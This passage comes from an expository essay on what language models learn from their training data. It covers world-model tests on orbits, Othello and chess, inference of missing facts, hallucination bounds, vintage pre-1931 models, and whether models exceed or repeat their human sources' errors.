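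The orbit network did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further on true values of the gravitational force and had it predict the rest. They fed its predictions to a symbolic regression program, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. With the oracle's predictions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times, so the method can find the law when the predictions follow it.

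The five formulas are not necessarily laws that the network contains. A program that must fit a formula to poor predictions will produce some formula, and probably a different one for each sample. The experiment does show that the network predicted orbits almost perfectly but forces poorly, even though a force law had generated every orbit in the training data.

The Othello results hint at what such networks learn instead. After the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. In the probe, too, networks were more likely to confuse two boards when the same moves were legal on both. The Connect 4 example would lead one to expect this, since a network trained to predict the next move gains little from telling such boards apart.

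The probe can also make a network look worse than it is. One transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) trained on Othello games scored no better on the probe than an untrained copy. But when both then learned to tell which player had more disks, the Othello-trained network was right 96 percent of the time and the copy 75 percent. The Othello-trained network had evidently learned something about the board that the probe did not detect.

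### Kepler with a long memory, Newton with a short one

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The network started training with no information about which bins were neighbors, so it had to learn this from the data. It learned this only roughly, and when Liu and colleagues tried to read the true coordinates from its codes for the bins, they got an R² of about 0.86. A network that represents position this imprecisely can hardly work out distances, which it needs to arrive at an inverse-square law.

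They also measured how the problem grows with the number of bins, using small networks and simple waves in place of orbits. With V bins and D training tokens, the fit was

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for an equally good picture of position.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues dropped the bins and gave the network plain numbers. But small errors then built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Vafa and colleagues had also tried plain numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues solved the problem of growing errors by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With well-chosen settings, plain numbers then beat bins at every amount of data they tried.

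The network still did not consistently use Newton's law. When Liu and colleagues gave it 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from the network's activity with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. It seemed to be fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve, as Kepler would have done. When they gave it only the last two positions, the result reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

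Two positions suffice because of the form of Newton's law. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. Two points are too few to fix an ellipse without the force law, so a network that sees only two has to work out the force or something equivalent.

The reply undermines one reading of the earlier result, that transformers cannot learn Newtonian forces from orbits. It also shows that the choice of data format can stop a network from learning the right structure. But it gives a cleaner example of a network predicting accurately without that structure. The networks with long contexts predicted better than those with short ones, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the networks by prediction error would therefore have meant choosing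 a Keplerian model over a Newtonian one.

A planet alone with its star follows an ellipse, so more observations of such orbits would never show that a model based on ellipses was wrong. That model would fail if a second star passed by, whereas a law of force would still apply. Liu and colleagues speculate that their Newtonian networks would handle such unfamiliar cases better. Their probes show that the networks' internal activity encodes the force, but not that the networks would use it in a new task.

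The short context also depended on a simplification. In Liu and colleagues' simulations every star pulls equally hard, while in the original ones the star's mass varied tenfold. A planet's speed can be calculated from two positions, but how strongly its star bends its path cannot, so the network would have needed at least a third position if the stars' masses were unknown. The researchers also knew to shorten the context because they already knew what kind of law they were looking for.

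### Searching for the illegal move

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) examines whether a network that hardly ever breaks the rules of chess has learned them. It defines a network as sound if its next move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. The definition does not require the network to know every legal move, because theory rules out learning a complete set of rules from examples alone in the general case. Finding a counterexample proves a network unsound, but failing to find one does not prove it sound.

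Researchers trained 24 chess networks with 86 million parameters each, some on random games and some on skilled ones. In ordinary test games, the best network made legal moves 99.98 percent of the time. An adversary then played White against each network, always choosing the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply.

None of the networks was sound. One trained on 10 million random games made legal moves 99.86 percent of the time in ordinary tests, but the adversary forced an error in 97 percent of its games. In slightly more than half of those games, the network declared the game over too early, and in the rest it made an illegal move.

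When games began with openings from the training data, the networks trained on skilled play seemed more robust, contrary to the taxi and Othello results. From those openings, the adversary succeeded less than 40 percent of the time against a network trained on 16 million human games. When Balogh and Jelasity began with 60 random legal moves instead, the adversary succeeded 86 percent of the time. They suggest that a network trained on good games chooses moves that lead back to familiar positions, which hides how little it has learned about unfamiliar ones.

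Some of the 24 networks had learned to give equal probability to every legal move, including the foolish ones that skilled players avoid. These networks usually lasted longer against the adversary, but many still broke down abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in training. The rules of chess don't change after move 150, so these networks had learned something tied to the length of the game.

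Balogh and Jelasity also found that a network could report the board correctly but appear not to use it when choosing moves. They had trained some networks to report the board as well as predict moves, and the one trained on human games reported it with almost perfect accuracy. They then used an adversary that tried to confuse this report. About 98 percent of the illegal moves the adversary provoked were also illegal on the board the network reported. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, changing the board inside the network changed its moves. Balogh and Jelasity's evidence is less direct, because they read only the network's last layer and did not edit its activity. The network may have used the board at an earlier stage.

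### From small networks to frontier systems

The networks in these experiments have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each was trained on a single kind of sequence. The orbit network's training data contained no text about gravity, while a large language model's includes thousands of textbooks that state Newton's law, along with street maps and the rules of chess. The specific failures are therefore weak evidence about frontier systems, and the percentages don't apply to them. For example, the taxi experiment doesn't show that a current chatbot has an incoherent map of Manhattan.

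A model of any size can have a low average error on familiar data and still have learned a wrong structure, as long as its errors fall in situations that the data rarely contain. More varied data rule out more wrong structures, and frontier systems have far more varied data than any of these networks. It is still hard to measure how wrong a frontier system's structure could be, because the tests need a complete and correct set of rules to compare the system with, and no such set exists for most of what people ask about.

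The direct evidence is limited and getting old. In their taxi paper, Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. They then gave it pairs of clue sets that were worded differently but allowed the same arrangements, and asked whether a further statement could be true. GPT-4's compression score was only 0.21, meaning that for most puzzles it accepted some statement after one set of clues and rejected it after the other. The best of the eight models scored 0.53.

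The orbit paper includes a small test of three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vafa and colleagues gave each model 450 positions of a planet around its sun, with a number attached to 10 of them, and asked for the missing numbers. They did not tell the models that the numbers were the strength of gravity. The masses don't change within one solar system, so the force is a constant divided by the square of the distance, and one known value is enough to work out the rest. Most of the models' answers were poor. All three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, but they failed to recognize that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

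Evidence also suggests that frontier systems can infer a general law from specific cases. Anthropic (2026) describes a particle physics result that began with formulas researchers had worked out by hand for small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the formulas, found a pattern and proposed a general formula for any number of gluons. Another version of GPT-5.2 then independently derived the same formula and proved it after about 12 hours of reasoning. None of the small networks did anything like this. But GPT-5.2 worked with explicit formulas, and a proof and separate checks confirmed the answer. Its success is therefore weak evidence about the answers a model gives without writing out its reasoning, where an error in its picture of the world could go unnoticed.

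## Missing facts that can be inferred and missing facts that cannot

The general formula that GPT-5.2 found for gluons was missing from the record, but the cases already worked out by hand implied it. If a stranger's birthday is missing, it cannot be inferred from the rest of the record.

Many facts fall between these two. A birthday is one of 365 days, so specifying it takes log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits, where a bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. If someone mentions that the stranger was born in December, 31 days remain, and specifying the birthday takes only about 5 bits. A fact can be inferred to the extent that the rest of the record narrows it down.

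### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can infer a fact that none of its training documents states. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a little further (finetuning) on statements about how far five places, identified only by labels, were from well-known cities. One statement, for example, gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km.

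One distance from a known city places the unknown city somewhere on a circle on the globe. Two such circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance identifies the right one. Together, the statements therefore implied that City 50337 was Paris, though none did alone. To rule out shortcuts, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added random errors to the distances.

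Researchers trained ten versions of GPT-3.5, each on about 5,000 distance statements per hidden place. They then asked the models which city each place was, which country it was in and what people ate there, without including any distances in the prompt or letting the models reason in writing. The models consistently favored the right answer for a place more than they favored that same answer when asked about another hidden place. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the distance statements into the prompt, so the trained models had probably drawn the inference during training. In other tasks, models learned how biased a coin was from the results of single tosses, or wrote out a mathematical function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs.

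Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, and the models failed completely on some functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task that both attempted. The city task was also relatively easy, because GPT-3.5 had surely read about Paris many thousands of times and lacked only the link between Paris and a number. Rebuilding a whole missing subject would require inferring much more.

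### Removing a subject before training

Some researchers now remove whole subjects from pretraining data, often to keep models from learning things that could help someone make a weapon. Their experiments show how much of a subject a model can rebuild from the remaining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that used a list of suspect terms and then a small classifier to remove documents related to biological threats. It reports that this kept the target knowledge out of the models. *DETER* (2026) cautions that any such filter only estimates what a model will learn from the documents that remain.

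Part of the difficulty is that subjects overlap. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia without its biology articles. They trained a second model without the medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well, because those were the most likely to contain biology. The first model needed 325 steps of further training to learn the missing biology and the second needed 350, so the neighboring subjects had apparently helped the first model only slightly.

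*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. A model pretrained without viral proteins made worse predictions about them, and its rank correlation with laboratory measurements was 0.116 lower than an unfiltered model's. After finetuning on a mix of viral and other data, it was still 0.063 lower. The gap closed only when the researchers first trained the model on the sequences they had withheld. Although viral proteins obey the same chemistry as other proteins, training on the others did not make up for the missing viral data.

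In chess, a player whose king is under attack, or in check, must end the attack at once. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on games without any checks and then gave them positions with a check. Among the legal replies, the models' first choice matched the move from the actual game about two thirds of the time, almost as often as for models trained on ordinary games.

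The models often missed the rule that a player must get out of check. The smallest model assigned 57 percent of its probability to legal replies when a knight gave check, and 39 percent when the only legal reply was to block the attack. After about 3,000 example replies to knight checks, its probability of a legal reply rose to 90 percent for knight checks but fell to 35 percent for positions that required a block. Blocking improved only when the researchers supplied examples of blocks. This pattern makes sense because games without checks still show which moves are strong and which squares a king avoids, but not what a player must do once the king is attacked.

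Models that had never been trained to predict replies to check learned quickly once the missing examples were restored. At best, they needed less than 1 percent of the training text that a new model needs to reach the same level, or 3 to 8 percent counting some steps that restart training. They needed 2.4 to 16 times as much text to learn a scrambled version of the rule, which is as hard for new models to learn as the real one, so much of the saving came from what they had already learned about chess. A 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained on very little text about the programming language Rust caught up in a similar way. Marosi and Antal also cite a 2026 study in which Rathi and Radford filtered out a medical subject, and further training restored it with less than 0.2 percent of the original amount of text.

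Models trained without those examples fell further behind models trained with them as training went on. The rest of the record made the missing skill easy to teach, but the models learned only part of it from that record alone.

Marosi and Antal's test on molecules separates what can be inferred from what cannot. SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text, with matching digits to mark where a ring of atoms closes. A model never trained to predict the closing digit gave it a probability of 0.0004. After the researchers restored this part of the training, the probability rose to 0.36 in two steps. The rest of the molecule may well imply that a ring closes at that point, but marking it with a digit is a convention that can't be inferred from chemistry.

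### Birthdays and the missing mass

Birthdays are the standard example of facts with no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

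Suppose a model's record contains N statements of birthdays, drawn at random from all those that people make. The missing mass is the chance that the next statement drawn concerns someone who is not in the record. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, even though it depends on people missing from the record, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

Take one of the N statements at random and hide it. The person it concerns is absent from the other N − 1 statements only if the record mentioned that person exactly once. So the chance of hiding a statement about a "new" person is the share of statements about people who appear once, called the singleton rate. The hidden statement is also just like a fresh draw, which means that this share estimates the missing mass:

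missing mass ≈ number of people mentioned exactly once / N

Suppose the record holds 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people mentioned only once. The missing mass, the share of new questions about people the record never mentions, is then about 20 percent. A model with perfect memory answers the other 80 percent correctly. On the missing 20 percent it can only guess, and is wrong 364 times in 365, so its overall error rate is 0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 19.9 percent. All these errors concern people absent from the record. The model remembers the birthdays of the 20 million people mentioned once, and we use their number only to estimate the missing mass.

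Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this idea into a lower bound on how often a language model states falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and may decline to answer. With at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the number of possible wrong answers, here 364, and δ measures how far the model departs from calibration. In the example, the second and third terms come to about 0.005 and 0.015, so a model with δ = 0 must be wrong at least 18 percent of the time. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model errs at most 20.1 percent of the time, so the bound is close to the best possible. It needs a lot of data, however. With only 10,000 statements the third term alone is 0.90, and the bound is empty.

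The theorem holds for any learning procedure, so a larger or cleverer model gains nothing under its assumptions. Those assumptions are strict:

- Every correct answer is an independent random pick from equally likely options, so that no birthday gives any hint about another.
- The questions come from the same distribution as the training data. If users mostly ask about famous people, the real error rate will be lower.
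- The training data contain no errors, and there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these two conditions fail.

The example of the stranger born in December breaks the first assumption, because each day in that month is about 12 times as likely as an average day of the year. A model that uses the hint will guess right more often. *Innovation* (2026) explains that Kalai and Vempala also considered a weaker condition, in which some unseen statements may be more likely to be true than others, up to a fixed factor. The more the record implies about the missing facts, the larger that factor has to be. So the bound is strongest for arbitrary facts and weak for facts a model could infer.

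### How abstaining escapes the bound

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no false statements. This is consistent with the theorem because of δ, which compares how often the model produces a certain set of answers with how often they occur in the record. The set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability above 1/E.

Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates when it has no information about a birthday. Its δ is 0 and it is wrong 19.9 percent of the time. A second model says "I don't know" in the same cases and is never wrong. It gives that answer to 20 percent of questions, but the answer never appears in the record, because people who don't know a stranger's birthday have no reason to say so in writing. The second model's δ is therefore 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate and makes the bound negative.

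Pretraining favors the first model because it rewards matching the record. The bound therefore applies mainly to models fresh from pretraining, and later training can teach a model to decline. Kalai and colleagues think that common tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. They propose telling the model in advance that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence it should have before it answers. At t = 0.9, this means deducting 9 points for a wrong answer. A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of about −9, against 0 for "I don't know". To learn the birthday, a model that declines still has to look it up or ask.

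### Models that stop in 1930

It is hard to test whether a model can infer large facts missing from its training data, because an ordinary model's data include almost everything researchers could test it on. A vintage model, trained only on text written before a chosen date, allows a more direct test because researchers know what happened after that date and the training data do not include it.

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1913 is no substitute, because even a good imitation doesn't remove what the model has learned about 1950. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked expert readers to pick the one authentic passage out of four. They chose real prose from 1905–1914 in 56 percent of cases, a model finetuned on such prose in 30 percent, and unmodified GPT-4o in 10 percent. Model output was sometimes recognizable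 because it mentioned that something was not yet known in 1914. Newer models imitate the past better. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark on representing the past, the modern model Kimi K3 had an average dating error of 6.6 years, compared with 12.6 for a vintage model.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained that vintage model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, they measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from the *New York Times* were to the model, using its pretraining loss converted to bits per byte of text. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

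Some of this rise may come from new words and styles of writing rather than unforeseen events. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on several vintage models, including their own TypewriterLM, and on a modern Llama model. The vintage models' surprise rose around their cutoffs while Llama's stayed flat, so the later descriptions are not inherently harder to predict. But Llama has learned both the later events and the later vocabulary, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

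Talkie's forecasts mix sense with period fantasy. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes its version of 2026, in which steamships cross between London and New York in ten days. When asked about a second world war, it predicted that one was unlikely because the nations had had enough of fighting, but it named tension between China and Japan as a danger. In another user's test, mentioned in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, talkie predicted a world war for 1936. Answers that vary this much are weak evidence of foresight, and whether a particular war breaks out in a particular year is partly arbitrary anyway.

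For a fairer comparison, Levine and colleagues built a twin model with the same architecture and amount of computation, but trained it on modern web text. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests, especially tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on language understanding and arithmetic. The rest of the gap may have causes other than missing facts. Machines had transcribed talkie's text from scanned pages, often badly, and in a separate experiment a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70 percent.

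The programming test comes closest to requiring something absent from the record. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and gave them 100 attempts at writing each new one. The models did far worse than their modern twins, though performance improved slowly with model size. Every correct solution was either a one-line program or a small edit to an example in the prompt. In the most impressive case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this to suggest some understanding of inverse functions. It might also have been luck, since the example needed only a small change and the model had 100 attempts.

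### Later facts that leak in

All of these results depend on keeping information from after the cutoff date out of talkie's training, and some got in. Talkie correctly names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and lists laws from his New Deal. Levine and colleagues add that it has picked up some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later information can enter the training data through introductions and footnotes added to old books, and through wrong dates in library records. The conversation training added another route, because a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged talkie's answers.

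Luo and colleagues tried to measure the leakage by asking vintage models to explain events and say when they happened. Talkie's chat version gave the right year and some other correct detail for 34.5 percent of events before its cutoff, but for almost none of the 1,025 later events. When the year was not required, it was right about 0.9 percent of the later events, or about nine. TypewriterLM gave both the right year and another correct detail for only 6.2 percent of events before its cutoff. Its low score for later events is therefore weaker evidence that little leaked, because a model that reproduces little of its training data will also reproduce few of the leaks.

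The leaks can be hard to spot. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a publication that began before 1913 and continued for decades. The library catalog listed only the series' first year, so the later volumes passed the filter. Nine leaked events in a thousand would hardly matter in a study of Victorian prose style, but a single leaked passage could make a model appear to have discovered a scientific result that it had read in its training data.

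### A 1911 cutoff and general relativity

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose judging AI systems more generally by whether they can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

Whether the scientific record implied general relativity depends on the date. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) argues that the accepted physics of 1900 would have counted strongly against the theory, and that the physics of a few years later would have favored it. Special relativity, from 1905, rules out influences faster than light, but Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance. Measurements had also found that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, which is a coincidence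 in Newton's theory. Mercury's orbit drifted by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law predicted. General relativity accounts for all three, so in 1911 it was not an arbitrary missing fact like a person's birthday.

The evidence available in 1911 gave only limited support for general relativity. Gunnar Nordström soon proposed a rival theory that was also consistent with special relativity, though it got Mercury's drift wrong. Astronomers did not measure the bending of starlight by the sun, the most famous test of general relativity, until 1919. A model with a 1911 cutoff might therefore arrive at the right theory without enough evidence to be sure of it.

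Current vintage models are far from this. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt at such a reconstruction, Machina Mirabilis. Luo and colleagues tested GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on text from before 1900, on the harder part of a grade-school science test. It scored 24 percent, about what guessing would give, while Talkie scored 36 percent. The modern wording may have held them back a little, since GPT-1900 improved from 32 to 36 percent on a different test after the researchers rewrote the questions in older prose. GPT-1900's chat version learned to converse from answers that a modern model wrote freely, so if it ever expressed an idea from modern physics, those answers would be an obvious possible source.

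Larger vintage models may do better. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release one comparable to GPT-3 that summer. They estimated that more than a trillion tokens of historical text were available, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. *Chronologic*, from September 2026, still used the 13-billion-parameter talkie.

Disguising a historical problem so that a modern model won't recognize it does not work well either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on pairs of rival theories, asking which of the two reinterpreted the existing evidence. The model was right 87 percent of the time with the historical names in place, but only 48 percent with the names replaced, where chance is 50 percent. It still scored 100 percent on relativity with the names replaced, because the theory's characteristic expression (1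 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognizable whatever the symbols are called. The model had evidently relied on recognition when it did well.

Before claiming that a vintage model discovered an idea, its builders would first have to show that the idea was absent from everything that shaped the model, including any modern model that wrote or graded its answers. They can test for leaks by asking about arbitrary facts that can't be inferred from earlier text. Nothing written before 1911 implies who won the American election of 1936, so if a model meant to know only pre-1911 text reliably names the winner, later information must have leaked into its training. A model that fails many such questions but recalls earlier elections well is more likely to be free of leaks.

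The number of attempts also matters. A program that runs through the calendar will name any stranger's birthday within 365 guesses. If a model writes a thousand theories and a physicist who has studied relativity picks out the right one, the physicist has supplied up to 10 bits of the answer, more than a birthday contains. The model would have to choose the theory over its rivals without such help, and then use it, for instance to calculate Mercury's 43 arcseconds. Training a second model without the relevant clues, such as Mercury's drift and the papers on special relativity, would also be worthwhile. If that model found the theory just as easily, the clues did not lead the first model to it.

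Researchers can avoid most problems with leaks by inventing a world with its own hidden laws, as *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also suggests. The simulated solar systems in Vafa and colleagues' orbit experiment were a limited version of this, although the hidden law was Newton's. No old book could contain an invented law, but one too similar to a real law might still be recognizable from its algebra.

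## When a model exceeds its human sources and when it repeats their errors

A model that learns from fallible people can make far fewer mistakes than they do, or it can repeat some of their mistakes more consistently than they do. The outcome depends largely on whether the people make different mistakes or the same ones.

### What a majority can correct

Suppose 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's error doesn't make anyone else's more likely. On average 60.6 of them are right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this kind of reasoning in 1785.

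Now suppose that in 20 percent of cases a shared error misleads all 101 people, such as a mistake in the textbook they all used at school. In the remaining cases, each person is right 75 percent of the time, independently of the others. Individual accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent. But the majority is wrong whenever the shared error occurs, so it can't be right more than 80 percent of the time, however many people vote.

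| People voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 77% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

With 11 people, the group with the shared error does slightly better because its members are more accurate when nothing misleads them. The limit becomes visible only in larger groups.

The right answer can get the most votes without a majority. If the people who get a question wrong choose many different answers, 20 votes out of 100 can be more than any wrong answer gets.

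### How a chess model beat its teachers

A language model can hold a vote of this kind among the people who wrote its training text. A setting called the temperature, τ, determines how the system chooses among the possible next tokens:

new probability ∝ (learned probability)^(1/τ)

At temperature τ = 1, the system uses the probabilities as learned. Lower temperatures favor the most probable option. If 60 percent of writers give one answer and 40 percent another, a model that has learned these proportions gives the first answer 60 percent of the time at τ = 1 and about 98 percent of the time at τ = 0.1.

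Lowering the temperature τ helps only if the more common answer is right. In the town where 70 percent of residents call the river a canal, a model at τ = 1 still writes "river" 30 percent of the time, but with τ near zero it almost always writes "canal".

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that imitates its sources perfectly cannot outperform the best of them at a temperature of 1, because its score is the average of theirs. The proof assumes that every source is equally likely to have written about each case. At a low temperature, the model can outperform all of its sources if their most common answer is better than the best source's answer.

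To test this, they trained three small networks on games from the chess website Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1000 for the first network, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first network's average chance of winning, as measured by the chess program Stockfish, by only about 2 percentage points, but in some positions the gain was more than 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then make one terrible move. Few other players would make that move in that position, so the vote removes it.

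The researchers attribute the third network's failure to a lack of variety in its training data. A player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but players rated 1500 may all miss the same things, and so may not resemble players rated 2000 who make random errors. The moves in the 1500 data were less varied, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Many of these were openings, where players may choose the same move because they all know it is good. The lower variety could therefore reflect shared knowledge as well as shared errors, and three networks are too few to settle the question.

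Zhang and colleagues add that their result is about removing errors. It gives no evidence that a model could find solutions that human experts could not.

### Sources who know different things

Voting is only one way for a model to exceed its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call it skill denoising and add two others, skill selection and skill generalization. To study all three, they built an artificial world of facts about people and places with invented names. They then trained small language models on paragraphs about this world written by simulated experts, each right about some facts and wrong about others.

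In the denoising experiment, the experts' errors were independent. With 100 experts who were each right on only 20 percent of the facts, the model was right on more than 80 percent when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, it was hardly better than a single expert.

In skill selection, the model learns each subject from the people who know it. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share their misconceptions, so a vote among everyone would fail. The model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. For two sources a and b, the condition is that the average of

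(accuracy of a − accuracy of b) × (share of text from a − share of text from b)

across all questions must be greater than zero.

For example, suppose 990 people wrongly believe a berry is poisonous and 10 botanists know it is safe. If each person writes one text about it, 99 percent of the texts are wrong. If each botanist writes 200 and everyone else still writes one, there are 2,000 correct texts and 990 wrong ones, so the most common answer is right. This sampling bias helps because the botanists write more than their share. It would hurt if they thought the belief too silly to write about.

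The experiment supports the general idea. Even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, a model trained on enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects was right almost every time. But the researchers apparently generated each expert's errors separately, so they did not directly test a case like the berry, where all the non-experts believe the same falsehood.

Skill generalization means answering a question that none of the sources could answer. If one expert knows who designed a bridge and another knows where that designer was born, the model can combine the two facts. A billion-parameter model answered 34 percent of such questions, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. When it first wrote out the connecting fact, it answered over 60 percent. The models that worked out that City 50337 was Paris did something similar with distances. Abreu and colleagues say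 their scheme does not cover the discovery of new skills.

### Popular falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested how language models answer questions when many people share an error. They wrote 817 questions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if the training text makes it likely. A model that imitates its training text better should give more of these answers.

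The results fitted this prediction. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. In another family of models, GPT-Neo/J, the largest was 17 percent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The best model answered 58 percent of questions truthfully, while a person with two minutes per question and internet access managed 94 percent. The 58 percent overstates the model's performance, since "no comment" counted as truthful. Only 21 percent of that model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 percent of the person's.

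For about half of the questions, Lin and colleagues had discarded candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which alone would lower that model's score. But larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse than smaller ones, and the researchers had not screened any questions against them. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so it is unlikely that the form of the questions caused the larger models' worse results.

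The main test used a temperature of zero. A similar setting removed scattered blunders in chess, but here it made the model give a popular falsehood whenever that was the most probable answer.

The trend has since reversed. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), the benchmark's creators report that more capable models now tend to score higher, and that this seems to hold even for models that have only been pretrained. They put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, close to human level on a new version with two answer choices per question, although they had no human score for that version. Further training after pretraining made models considerably more truthful. The improvement in models that have only been pretrained is harder to explain. Larger models may be better at telling from the context whether the writer is reliable, or their training text may contain more debunking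 of well-known myths, including discussion of TruthfulQA itself.

The benchmark is no longer very informative about the best models, partly because clues in its answers help identify the true ones. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple set of rules could score 79.6 percent on the original multiple-choice version without the questions. The two-answer version has a similar weakness. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The paper's project page reports that 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with only 6 percent of the false ones. These results don't prove that leading models rely on such clues, but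 they do make a high score weak evidence that a model has stopped repeating popular falsehoods, especially those that no benchmark has made famous.

Results on narrower subjects are less encouraging, though some are old. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested people and versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on myths about autism. The models were wrong on 42 to 49 percent of the items, more than the average person in the study. They did better on myths that the scientific literature has widely debunked, such as the claim that screen use causes autism. Skill selection would predict this, since experts have written a great deal on those subjects.

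*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models without internet access. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the factual correctness of its free-text answers. Those errors may come as much from gaps in what the models learned as from popular misconceptions.

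### When many models make the same mistake

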